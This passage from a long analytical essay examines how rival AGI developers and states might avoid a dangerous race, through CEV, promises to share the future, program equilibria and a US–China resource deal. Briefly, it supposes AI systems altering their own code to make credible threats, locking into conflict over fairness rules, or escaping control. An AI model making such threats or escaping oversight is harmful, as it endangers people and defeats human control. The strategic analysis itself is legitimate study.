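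Yudkowsky deals in a similar way with Dennis, an imaginary man who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Anyone may advise the programmers, who will delete the adviser's name from the advice before reading it. Hardly anyone would then recommend a general policy of giving the world to people like Dennis.

Dennis has no reason to accept the condition, and neither does a developer who is certain that its values are right. Yudkowsky therefore set aside projects that want to take over the world or that don't fear their own mistakes. He asked whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and answered, "I honestly don't know". He thought they would probably admit that they didn't know either, and could agree not to care for as long as they didn't know. This may be right, but the rivals that governments fear most are probably among the projects he set aside.

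### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

The Arbital article illustrates the argument with two imaginary scientists. Millikan believes that an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is a million times smaller. Each would object if the other programmed his own figure into an AI, and neither would accept a figure in between. But they could agree to build an AI that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability and favours simpler explanations, because each expects this AI to prove him right. They will find it easier to agree on this before the AI has produced an answer.

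Two people's extrapolated wishes may really differ, whereas an electron has only one mass. The article accepts this and makes a weaker claim. Alice and Bob may both expect their extrapolated wishes to conflict. But to win Carol's support for an AI that follows Alice's wishes instead of Bob's, Alice has to convince Carol that Alice's extrapolated wishes are closer to Carol's. Nobody has worked out any of these wishes yet, so Alice has little evidence to offer. Carol would do better to ask for her own wishes to count, and so would everyone else. That makes including everyone a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without much bargaining because it stands out.

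This argument depends on how little people know about whose extrapolated wishes would resemble their own. If Carol shares Alice's religion, she may reasonably guess that Alice's extrapolated wishes are closer to hers than Bob's are. A group of like-minded people who expected to control the AI could then prefer to leave others out of the extrapolation.

Bostrom's case for early collaboration addresses part of this problem. *Superintelligence 28* summarises his view that rivals should start to collaborate while they still don't know who will benefit more from doing so. But few people will take the project seriously so early, so Bostrom suggests beginning with a statement of principle. His "common good principle" is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". It is much vaguer than CEV because it includes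 no procedure for finding out what those ideals are, but a government or company could endorse it without understanding any alignment theory.

Rivals can agree on a shared goal more easily when they don't know who will win. Suppose, ignoring the risk of catastrophe, that rival A values a future run on its own values at 1, one run on rival B's values at 0.2 and one run on a shared goal at 0.7. If A and B are equally likely to win, A expects 0.6 from competing and so prefers the shared goal. If A later becomes 80 per cent likely to win, it expects 0.84 from competing and would rather withdraw. A prefers to compete whenever its chance of winning is above 62.5 per cent.

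A reader of *Superintelligence 28* objects that everyone would support the common good principle at first, but a party with an advantage would be unlikely to share it. The reader thinks only an early and "inextricably intertwined" collaboration could stop someone from cheating. The Arbital article also recognises the problem and recommends that Alice, Bob and Carol set up commitments or checks now, so that whoever builds the AI later will still follow the plan. It doesn't explain what these commitments or checks would be.

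### Developers who expect to lose

A binding shared goal could end the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers hurry and each expects 0.42. The risk of catastrophe is still 10 per cent with a careful winner and 30 per cent with a hasty one. If both developers are bound to use CEV, which each values at 0.7, each expects 0.63 when both are careful. A developer that hurries alone expects only 0.49, because it raises the risk without improving the goal. If its rival hurries, it expects 0.49 whether or not it hurries too, so neither developer can gain by hurrying.

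But suppose A expects to dislike what humanity would want on reflection and values CEV at only 0.4. Even if both developers are careful, A expects 0.36 from the deal, which is less than it expects from the race. A should accept a deal only if it values the shared goal at about 0.47 or more.

Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect few such losers. Better information would settle disagreements that rest on mistakes of fact. Hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas people who wish everyone well want much the same thing. The Arbital article adds that a vegan shouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. In a world with superintelligence, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small minority that cared strongly about protecting them could prevail.

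None of these reasons for hope guarantees agreement. People could also agree about what is right without wanting to do it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats people's motivation to promote the good as a separate requirement for ethical agreement to lead to a very good future.

A commenter on the Arbital article thinks CEV would fail to prevent conflict because it gives everyone equal weight. This would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and they are the people most able to wreck the plan. The natural way to stop people from fighting over AI would be to give each of them enough influence that they had no incentive to break the agreement. The commenter concedes that superintelligence might create enough wealth to satisfy everyone who just wants a happy, normal life. But many people also care about what happens in the rest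 of the world, and their wishes would still conflict.

Dividing the future among different values might satisfy more of these people. Yudkowsky thought a system based on individual wishes could be a good final arrangement but a dangerous first one. A collective procedure could later decide to give each person a separate domain, but if separate domains came first, there might be nobody able to correct a mistake in the rules between them.

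### Whose wishes count

CEV counts everyone now alive, but the commenter notes that it could instead count every creature whose wishes an AI can extrapolate, every human who has ever lived, or the people who would have existed in future generations. It could also weight people by their present influence. The commenter doubts that any of these options stands out enough to end the argument.

The Arbital article defends the boundary partly on moral grounds. If people would care about animals after enough reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Animals' own extrapolated wishes might be so strange that people would regret including them. The article also gives a political reason for leaving animals out. They aren't sponsoring the project and, like the dead, can't object to being excluded.

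CEV includes young children and uncontacted tribes, even though they can't influence the project any more than animals can. The article's reasons are that they will live in the resulting future, that ignoring them would be unfair, and that their relatives might object. The choice of whom to include therefore rests on both fairness and power, and people who weigh these differently could choose differently.

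States might find the choice especially hard to agree on. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population and Chinese people about 17 per cent. If extrapolated wishes still followed national or cultural lines, giving each person equal weight would favour China. An American government could accept equal weights only if it expected reflection to remove most of those differences, or if it feared losing the race.

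### Checking the result without taking control

The builders also have to decide whether to look at the result before letting the AI act on it. The Arbital article imagines the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence with CEV. If they look at the future it plans, they may be horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle and impose their own values instead. If they refuse on principle to look, they won't notice a fault that is about to turn their world into paperclips.

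Yudkowsky's compromise is a "Last Judge", a person who sees the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The builders may switch the AI off but may not steer it. If the judge says no, they may try a different definition of what humanity wants. Yudkowsky would allow only about three attempts, because builders who could try many versions could pick the future they liked best. Even three attempts give the winner of the race a small advantage, which a suspicious rival might resent.

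Yudkowsky also worried that the extrapolation could work as intended and still produce a harmful result. Suppose 80 per cent of people would remain selfish however long they reflected. They might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to rule it out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on humanity. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected at least three to be wrong.

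The later article gives more power to the people who build and pay for the AI. It proposes the following steps:

1. The AI extrapolates what everyone would want.
2. It extrapolates what the project's contributors would want, weighted by their contributions, and they approve or reject the first result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity's wishes again, leaving out any part of a person's thinking that would disregard everyone else if it had unchecked power.
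4. The contributors approve or reject this second result. If they reject it, the AI shuts down.

The veto protects contributors from a selfish majority, which should make them more willing to give up control. But a developer that lost the race wouldn't be a contributor to the winning project, so it would have no veto. Rivals could agree to count one another as contributors, though each could then block an outcome that the rest of humanity wanted.

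### Cederborg's objection

The Arbital article suggests settling disagreements that remain after extrapolation with a method Bostrom proposed in 2009 for weighing rival ethical theories. Each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament who can give way on some issues in return for more influence on others. The delegates bargain as if a random draw of votes would decide the outcome, though no draw takes place. Without this rule, a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

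In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) showed that the rule gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who believe everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the other delegates offer them something better. The others must treat even a few such votes as a real chance of disaster, so they agree to a lesser but certain punishment. Cederborg assumes that the fanatics prefer this to a small chance of the worst punishment.

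Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0, a random draw is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. Ordinary people would therefore do better to let the fanatics have the entire future in return for a promise not to hurt anyone.

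The bargain gets worse as the threat grows. If the fanatics' hell were worth −10,000, the random draw would be worth about −99, and ordinary people's delegates would accept a guaranteed punishment worth −90 to avoid it, which is worse than extinction. In the 2013 model, anyone who expected this outcome would have an enmity above 1 and might prefer to wreck the project.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to abandon the random draw as a starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. His concession leaves open how the delegates should bargain instead.

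Cederborg proposes giving each person a say over other people's preferences about them. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it showed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone. The rule would still need a careful definition of concern, since some fanatics believe that punishment saves a heretic's soul. Cederborg also argues more broadly that any AI designed to do what a group wants is dangerous to each individual in it, because billions of other people decide which preferences about that individual the AI adopts. He develops this argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025).

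Extrapolation might make every fanatic kinder, as Yudkowsky hopes it would Fred. Cederborg's example assumes that a few fanatics would remain, which nobody can yet test. But his objection also bears on the argument from early agreement. The article had recommended the parliamentary method since 2016, and the method's flaw was noticed only years later. People who agree on a procedure before they know its results may agree more easily partly because they haven't yet noticed their reasons to refuse.

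### A goal for the second AI

Yudkowsky never claimed that CEV was ready to use. In 2004 he wrote that he might abandon it within a year, and that a designer's good intentions would make no difference unless someone first solved alignment. According to the Arbital article, CEV is far too hard a goal for a first attempt at advanced AI, because terms such as "know more" are complicated and depend on value judgements, and because the AI would have to pursue an open-ended goal on its own.

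The article recommends building a more limited AI before attempting CEV if AGI might arrive within 20 years. This AI would carry out a specific task that removed the immediate danger. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky went further and wrote that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to think.

This delay makes CEV less useful for preventing a race. The winner would first build a powerful AI that followed the winner's instructions, and rivals would have to trust the winner to hand over control later. Sutskever and Brockman refused to trust Musk with a similar arrangement in 2017, even though they had worked with him for almost two years.

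### What would show rivals that the goal was real

A developer could gain a lot by secretly giving its AI the developer's own values instead of CEV. In the example where each developer values CEV at 0.7, both expect 0.63 if they are careful and keep their word. If A cheats but is just as careful as before, it expects 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.7, or about 0.77. A doesn't need to hurry to benefit from cheating, so B couldn't detect it by watching how fast A worked.

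B would need evidence about the goal itself. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom (2017) thinks it would probably be good for developers to be open about their goals and safety methods, and to let outsiders supervise their plans. He is more worried about openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities, because it could make the competition closer just as advanced AI arrives.

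A company may find it hard to show what goal it is giving its AI without also revealing how it trains the AI. It could easily publish a false goal, so inspectors would probably have to examine the training to check the claim, and they might learn enough to help a competitor catch up. Even full access might not be enough, since the developer itself might be mistaken about its AI's goals.

Rivals could strengthen the evidence by choosing the Last Judge together, or by each appointing a judge with the power to switch the AI off. A developer that accepted this would give up something valuable, which is more convincing than a statement of principle. But a rival's judge could threaten to use the veto unless the developer changed the AI's goal. And if the winner planned to build a limited AI first, the judges would need a way to keep their power after that AI was running.

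Partial trust could still make a race safer. Suppose two teams each value CEV as highly as their own values, at 1, and the other's private values at 0.2. If neither believes the other's promise, enmity is 0.8, and the 2013 model gives a 37.5 per cent risk of catastrophe when μ is 1 and no team knows any team's capability. If each is 50 per cent confident that the other is sincere, enmity falls to 0.4 and the risk falls to zero. But if each team knows its own capability, the same confidence reduces the risk only from 63 to 52 per cent. Even complete confidence would leave it at 33 per cent, because each team would still fear a less careful rival.

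## A promise by each developer to share the future with the loser

CEV would require rivals to accept one goal for all humanity. Each developer could instead keep its own values and promise to share the future with the loser if it wins. A proposal from an online forum on AI and decision theory describes such a promise between two imaginary chief executives, Alice and Bob, who are each racing to give a superintelligence their own values.

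### What Alice and Bob promise

Alice slows down her company's work now. If she still wins, and her superintelligence does what she intends, she tells it to pursue a mixture of her values and Bob's. Bob follows the same procedure. The weight on the loser's values depends on how likely the loser was to win and on the probability that both were really following the procedure. If Alice and Bob had equal chances, and Alice's AI estimates that probability at 60 per cent, Bob's values might count for 30 per cent instead of 50.

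Bob might lie to Alice about his intentions, but the proposal assumes that he couldn't deceive her superintelligence, which would examine his conduct and work out whether he would have shared. He can therefore gain from Alice's victory only if he really slows down and is willing to share. Alice is in the same position with Bob's AI.

The bargain covers only people who might build a superintelligence. Everyone else has nothing to offer and would depend on the winner's goodwill. A commenter asked why the two executives wouldn't agree on CEV for all humanity. The proposal's author replied that extrapolating the author's own values would produce something like that anyway, but accepted that a person's values could also be consistently selfish. If both developers were selfish, they could keep this bargain and leave nothing for anyone else.

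### Why a winner would share

Suppose Alice has won. Bob can no longer help or hurt her, so sharing would only leave her with less. Under causal decision theory, the rational action is the one with the best effects, so she should keep everything. Bob can foresee this, so he has no reason to slow down in return for her promise.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in other people's accurate predictions of what it will do. The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. A causal reasoner defects, because defecting scores more whatever the copy does. An LDT agent cooperates, because it reasons that the copy will make the same choice it makes.

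Although Alice and Bob aren't copies, each one's AI would predict what the other would have done. If Alice would keep everything if she won, Bob's AI would discover this in the futures where he wins and would give her nothing. Under LDT, she should therefore choose the policy that does best across both kinds of future, and follow it even after she knows she has won. Another commenter points out that honour is an everyday version of this idea, since an honourable person keeps a promise even after it stops benefiting them.

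The proposal works through ordinary cause and effect, because Alice's actions during the race leave evidence that Bob's AI later reads. A causal reasoner could therefore also gain by committing to share, if it could bind itself before the race ended. This suggests that Alice's decision theory may matter less than her ability to bind herself. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni adds that making such a commitment doesn't turn a causal reasoner into an LDT agent, because it might still act differently where its commitment couldn't affect anyone's predictions.

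### When half the future is enough

The proposal claims that racing leaves a developer worse off, because it destroys more good futures than it wins. Whether this is true depends on how large the loss and the gain are. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the proposal.

If Alice and Bob both slow down, alignment succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If only one races, success falls to 60 per cent and the racer wins 80 per cent of the time. If both race, success falls to 50 per cent. When they make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. Each values controlling all the world's resources at 1, and values either a catastrophe or getting nothing at 0.

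Without sharing, each developer expects 0.45 if both slow down and 0.25 if both race. A developer that races alone expects 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and its rival expects 0.12. Racing is better whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, but racing alone beats slowing down together by only 0.03. If a single racer reduced the chance of success below about 56 per cent, racing alone would be worth less than 0.45 and this would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the label fits a nuclear arms race but not the race for AI.

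Now suppose each developer promises the loser half of all resources, on condition that the loser also slowed down and would have shared. If value is linear in resources, half of them are worth 0.5, so mutual slowing is still worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to each developer. Racing alone is still worth 0.48, because a racer that wins keeps everything, so the promise doesn't change the incentive to race.

Diminishing returns can make the promise work. Suppose the value of resources to a developer is the square root of its share, so that a quarter is worth 0.5 and half is worth about 0.71. Each developer then gets 0.64 if both slow down and 0.48 if it races while the other slows, so neither gains by racing alone. But if Bob races, Alice gets 0.25 by racing and 0.12 by slowing, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. This is a trust game, in which Alice should slow down if she is more than about 45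 per cent confident that Bob will.

An unconditional promise works even when value is linear in resources. Suppose both developers must give the loser half of the resources, whatever the loser did during the race. Each then gets half whenever alignment succeeds. Each developer's expected value is 0.45 if both slow down, 0.30 if one races and 0.25 if both race, so slowing down is best whatever the other does.

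| Promise | Both slow | Racing alone | Slowing alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, linear value | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Conditional half, linear value | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Conditional half, square-root value | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Unconditional half, linear value | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A promise to share with the loser works better if it holds even when the loser cheated by racing. Under a conditional promise, a developer that races loses its claim on its rival's winnings but no longer has to share its own. Since racing has made it the likely winner, it benefits from this exchange. Under the unconditional promise, it would still have to share its winnings.

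The unconditional share could also be smaller than half. With linear value, a guaranteed share of just over 8 per cent is enough to make mutual slowing stable, and a share above 36 per cent makes slowing down the best choice whatever the rival does.

But neither developer would want to make an unconditional promise alone. If only Alice has to give up half, and value is linear, both developers race. Alice expects 0.125, half of what she would expect without the promise, while Bob expects 0.375. She could avoid this by making her promise depend on Bob's promise instead of on his conduct. She would then owe him half if he was bound to give her half, even if he raced. Once both had accepted these terms, they would face the payoffs in the last row of the table.

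Something would still have to hold the winner to its promise. A contract might make a company share its profits, but a court would have little power over the owner of a superintelligence or over rival states.

### Who has little reason to accept

In this example, a conditional half share supports mutual slowing only if a developer values half of the future at more than 53 per cent of the whole, since 0.9 × 0.53 is about 0.48. People with modest wants would value half at well over 53 per cent. A developer whose returns don't diminish would race, because it would value half at exactly 50 per cent.

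Spite makes it harder for a promise to share the future to work. A commenter on the proposal suspects that people in bitter conflicts often rank their own victory first, their enemy's defeat second and a compromise last. Such people would rather risk their own destruction for a chance to win everything, because contributing to an enemy's happiness disgusts them. The commenter admits that this view may be too cynical. But if Alice felt this way, offering her a larger share wouldn't help much, because she would still hate letting Bob have the rest.

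The proposal makes an exception for a developer who is certain that its own AI will be safe at any speed. If Alice believes this, racing alone is worth 0.80 to her, while a half share is worth at most 0.71, even with the square-root rule and no risk of catastrophe. According to the proposal, she shouldn't be so confident when many qualified alignment researchers tell her she might be wrong. Some developers may be certain anyway, and they would be the most dangerous ones to leave out of the bargain.

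A developer that is far behind might gain a lot from sharing, but has less to offer. Suppose both slow down, alignment again succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and Bob wins only one successful race in ten. If each developer's share matches its chance of winning, Bob gets a tenth of the resources whenever alignment succeeds. With square-root value, this raises his expected utility from 0.09 to 0.28, but Alice's only from 0.81 to 0.85. She gains because, when alignment succeeds, she is guaranteed nine tenths of the resources instead of having a 90 per cent chance of getting them all. A small doubt about Bob's sincerity could outweigh that gain.

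### Promises made before victory

A critic of the proposal argues that Alice can slow down today, but she can't instruct a superintelligence to share until she has one. Until then, she can only say, or tell herself, that she will. This is cheap talk, a statement she can make or go back on without penalty. After winning, she would have no incentive to follow through, and someone else might have taken power by then and be making the decision instead.

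The proposal's reply is that Bob's AI would know whether Alice was sincere. But the AI would also have to predict what Alice, or whoever had replaced her, would have done with complete power in a future that never happened. A superintelligence might manage this, although according to the proposal it could overestimate or underestimate the probability that the promise would have been kept. Even a perfect prediction would come too late to help Bob decide whether to slow down, because he has to decide before any superintelligence exists, using his own judgement of Alice.

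Another commenter thinks developers are unlikely to judge their competitors generously. The leaders of major AI companies have probably dealt with a lot of deception, at least as its targets, so a clever argument for slowing down and trusting a competitor would put them on their guard. The commenter expects more from whistleblower protections, licences, enforceable charters and mandatory safety evaluations by outsiders, all of which constrain a developer before it wins.

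Even two sincere developers could fail to reach the good equilibrium if they started with different expectations. If Alice thinks Bob doesn't understand LDT, or would share too little, she races. Bob sees her racing and does the same, and neither learns whether the other would have kept the bargain. *Racing to Ruin* analyses a similar problem in a model of two firms that would each prefer to stop if and only if the other stopped. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. If both think it unlikely, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If they are moderately confident, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. The model guarantees some coordination only when confidence is high. Explaining the bargain to both executives would therefore not be enough, since each must also believe that the other has accepted it.

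One sympathetic commenter thought it would take years to make the idea common knowledge among everyone who might build AGI. The author replied that, with so little time left, convincing the current heads of the major AI companies might provide most of the benefit. At least fewer people would then have to trust one another. But a chief executive's agreement wouldn't bind the company's board, investors or government, and any of them might control the AI in the end.

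### Strategies that the other side can read

The decision theory also gives little protection against a rival who only claims to accept it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT*, discusses Wei Dai's example of 99 LDT agents and one causal reasoner who play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas without seeing each other's code. The LDT agents all cooperate to avoid accidentally defecting against one another, while the causal reasoner defects and does best. If Alice can't tell which kind of agent Bob is, he can exploit her willingness to cooperate.

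Game theorists have studied what changes when players can read each other's strategies. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the idea that a player can gain by committing to a conditional choice goes back at least to Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining in 1956. In 1971 Nigel Howard analysed games in which one player's strategy could depend on the other's action. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

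A simple program of this kind cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither player can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other program would then defect too. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that this is fragile, because if two people write slightly different versions of the program, the versions defect against each other. Alice and Bob would have the same problem if each rewarded only a promise worded exactly like their own.

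Some researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Others have designed programs that simulate the other program to see what it would do, but if each program simulates the other, the simulations never end. Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent. If this probability is 5 per cent and two such programs meet, the chain of simulations has an average length of 20 and always ends in cooperation.

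This is harder with several developers. If each program simulates two others, each simulation starts almost two new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* compares this growth to a hydra. A bargain among five AI companies would need a different method, such as a shared source of random numbers that determines when all the programs stop.

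Reading real code has also proved difficult. Glass recounts that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source code, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed their opponents' code and adapted to it, so AI may make such games more practical.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a game that closely resembles Alice and Bob's. One player receives 60 units and either keeps them all or splits them equally with a second player, who has no say. Before deciding, the first player can read the second player's strategy, a short plain-language document explaining how the second player would act in the first player's place. A language model reads both players' strategies and works out what the first player's strategy requires.

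Glass assumes diminishing returns, so the giver loses only about a fifth of what the receiver gains. In a tournament of nine strategies, "Mirror" scored highest. It shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it. The strategy that never shared came last, and the one that always shared came second to last.

Glass then varied how much players valued half of the resources. The selfish strategy took over when half was worth less than 50 per cent of the whole, tied with three conditional strategies at exactly 50 per cent, and had almost disappeared by 55 per cent. This agrees with the results for Alice and Bob, where a conditional share made no difference when value was linear. Their threshold is slightly higher, at 53 per cent, because they can also improve their chances of winning by racing. Players in Glass's game can't do that, and they face no risk of catastrophe.

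The same study shows that the promise alone doesn't guarantee sharing. When two Mirrors meet, each shares if the other would, so it is consistent for both to share or for both to keep everything, and the documents don't determine which will happen. The language model chose sharing, but Glass attributes this to the judge and not to the strategies. If the AIs built by Alice and Bob each concluded that the other's builder would have kept everything, both would be correct. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* raises the same problem for updateless decision theory (a version of LDT), which doesn't explain how two agents that follow it could come to predict and trust each other.

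Conditional cooperators may also punish each other over how they treat a third party. In the tournament, "Cooperation coalition" took everything from players who were generous to selfish ones, while "Chivalry" took everything from players who would exploit the unconditionally generous. Both were willing to cooperate, but they refused to share with each other. If a third developer, Carol, joined the race, Alice's AI might deny Bob his share because of how he would have treated Carol, even if he would have been fair to Alice.

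In all these games, the strategy that the other side reads is the one that will make the decision, so a player can't submit a strategy that shares and then keep everything. Alice, however, could sign a promise to share and change her mind after winning. Bob would need to read something that controls the outcome, such as the instructions in an AI that Alice could no longer alter.

One commenter suggests that the first developer to gain a decisive strategic advantage could keep it secret, wait for the next AI to appear and see whether that AI chose to share. The winner then wouldn't need to guess what its rival would have done. But it would have to let the rival finish a system that might escape control, and it would need enough power to stop that system if it did.

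### When developers rush to commit first

Even if developers found a way to bind themselves, they would still have to agree on the shares. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) credits Kalai and colleagues with a "folk theorem" for players who can make any commitment they like. Roughly, the theorem shows that any possible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.

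In the example with linear value, Alice and Bob can each guarantee themselves 0.25 by racing. If both slow down, they have 0.90 to divide between them. Each should therefore accept any share above about 28 per cent, because it is worth more than the 0.25 from racing. An even split is only one of many possible bargains, and each developer has a reason to commit to a more favourable one before the other does.

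The critic who objected to cheap talk illustrates the danger with different numbers. Suppose alignment always fails if both developers race and always succeeds otherwise. A developer that races alone wins 80 per cent of the time. If nobody shares, mutual slowing is worth 0.5 to each developer and mutual racing is worth 0. When only one races, the outcome is worth 0.8 to that developer and 0.2 to the other. If Bob is sure that Alice will race, he does best by slowing down and accepting 0.2. Alice therefore has reason to convince him that she will race whatever he does. Bob has the same reason to convince her, and if both commit to racing, catastrophe is certain.

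This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, a book review, retells a gentler example in which two people must meet to collect a prize. One of them gives their location by radio and says that the radio can transmit but not receive. The other can't argue, so has to spend two days climbing rocks and crossing streams to get there, and later learns that the first broke the radio on purpose.

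*The Commitment Races problem* applies this logic to AI. Agents that care only about the consequences of their actions will give in to a credible threat, and will make one if they expect the victim to give in. Each therefore benefits from committing before it learns the other's commitments. They would do better as a group if they all first spent more time learning about the world and one another, but an agent that waits may find that its rival has already decided how they will share.

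AI systems might be especially good at making such commitments, because they could alter their own code. *The Commitment Races problem* mentions a toddler who used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat, but an AI might be able to. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against, or might not expect their reputation to matter. The post makes these claims tentatively and concludes that the problem might be serious.

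Even a commitment to resist bullying can backfire. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each promise to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand, but use different definitions of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When the two systems meet, each sees the other as a bully, and their promises lock them into a war.

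A small disagreement over how to divide resources could leave both developers with nothing. Suppose the value Alice gets from resources is proportional to their square root, the value Bob gets is proportional to their amount, and both get nothing if they can't agree. The Nash solution gives Alice about 33 per cent of the resources, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her about 38 per cent. If Bob's AI has committed to punishing any demand above 33 per cent, and Alice's has committed to punishing any offer below 38 per cent, both developers get nothing because of a gap of 5 percentage points.

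Some writers on LDT suggest a less rigid response, in which Alice's AI accepts an offer it considers unfair with a probability just low enough that Bob gains nothing by making it. Bob would keep 67 per cent under his own proposal and 62 per cent under the one that Alice considers fair. If her AI accepts his offer slightly less than 93 per cent of the time, he expects a little under 62 per cent and has no reason to hold out for more. The two would then fight about 7 per cent of the time instead of always.

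This response works only on a rival whose behaviour depends on what it expects Alice to do. If Bob's AI would make the same demand anyway, refusing it only risks a conflict. An agent could therefore benefit from making itself unresponsive, or from appearing to be. The proposal requires the winner's AI to choose a mixture of values that doesn't reward threats, but doesn't specify how the AI should tell a threat from a reasonable demand. Alice and Bob would have to settle that before making binding promises, while each could still gain by committing first.

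## A deal between the United States and China to divide future resources

Alice and Bob's bargain relies on the winner choosing to share after it has won. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the research group Forethought considers a deal that would instead bind the winner in advance. The United States and China would agree on how to divide future resources while neither knew which of them would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage. They would then install automated systems to monitor and enforce the agreement.

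As with insurance, the two countries have to make the deal before they know who will win, because a power that has pulled clearly ahead has no selfish reason to offer the other anything. They would therefore have to agree before or early in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. Forethought compares several kinds of early agreement and thinks deals between major powers look the most promising but also the hardest to achieve.

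### The arithmetic of an even split

In Forethought's example, each power controls 10 units of resources today. The power that gains a decisive advantage will control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each has an even chance of winning. Both have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same value. One unit is worth 0, 10 units are worth 1, 100 units are worth 2 and 10,000 units are worth 4.

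Racing for everything has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If the powers split the 10,000 units evenly, each gets 5,000, which has a utility of about 3.70. The deal therefore gives each power fifty times the guaranteed amount it would accept instead of racing.

Each power would also rather gamble than stay as it is, since its present 10 units are worth only 1. A moratorium that froze both powers at their present size would be harder to sell than a deal that let both grow, at least in this example, which includes no risk of catastrophe.

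Now suppose the United States wins with probability p. Racing is worth 4p to it, so it accepts half of the resources if

log₁₀(5,000) ≥ 4p, which means p ≤ 3.70/4 ≈ 0.925.

China wins with probability 1 − p and accepts half if that probability is no more than 0.925. Both powers therefore accept an even split whenever p is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range the favourite wants more than half, but some unequal split is still acceptable to both.

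The United States will accept no less than 10^(4p) units, and China no less than 10^(4(1 − p)). The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after both have received their minimum.

| US chance of winning | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
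| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The gain shrinks as a leader emerges because the leader's minimum rises far more than the other power's minimum falls. Between the top and bottom rows, the American minimum rises by about 9,000 units, while the Chinese minimum falls by 99.

### What it costs to wait

Forethought argues that the United States and China should strike a deal as early as possible, whatever the odds, because waiting reduces the gain they can expect from it. Their best estimate of next year's odds is this year's odds, since they would already have allowed for any shift they expected. But new information will move the odds, and a move away from even odds reduces the gain from a deal by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it.

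Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning now, and that in a year its chance is equally likely to be 70 or 90 per cent. The gain from a deal is 8,409 units today. In a year it will be 9,353 if the chance has fallen to 70 per cent and 6,016 if it has risen to 90, an average of 7,685.

The United States, as the leader, may still prefer to wait. If the powers always divide the gain evenly, it gets 5,789 units by agreeing now. By waiting, it gets either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091. China gets 4,211 units by agreeing now but values waiting at only 3,759. China could therefore offer the United States 6,150 units today, and both would do better than by waiting.

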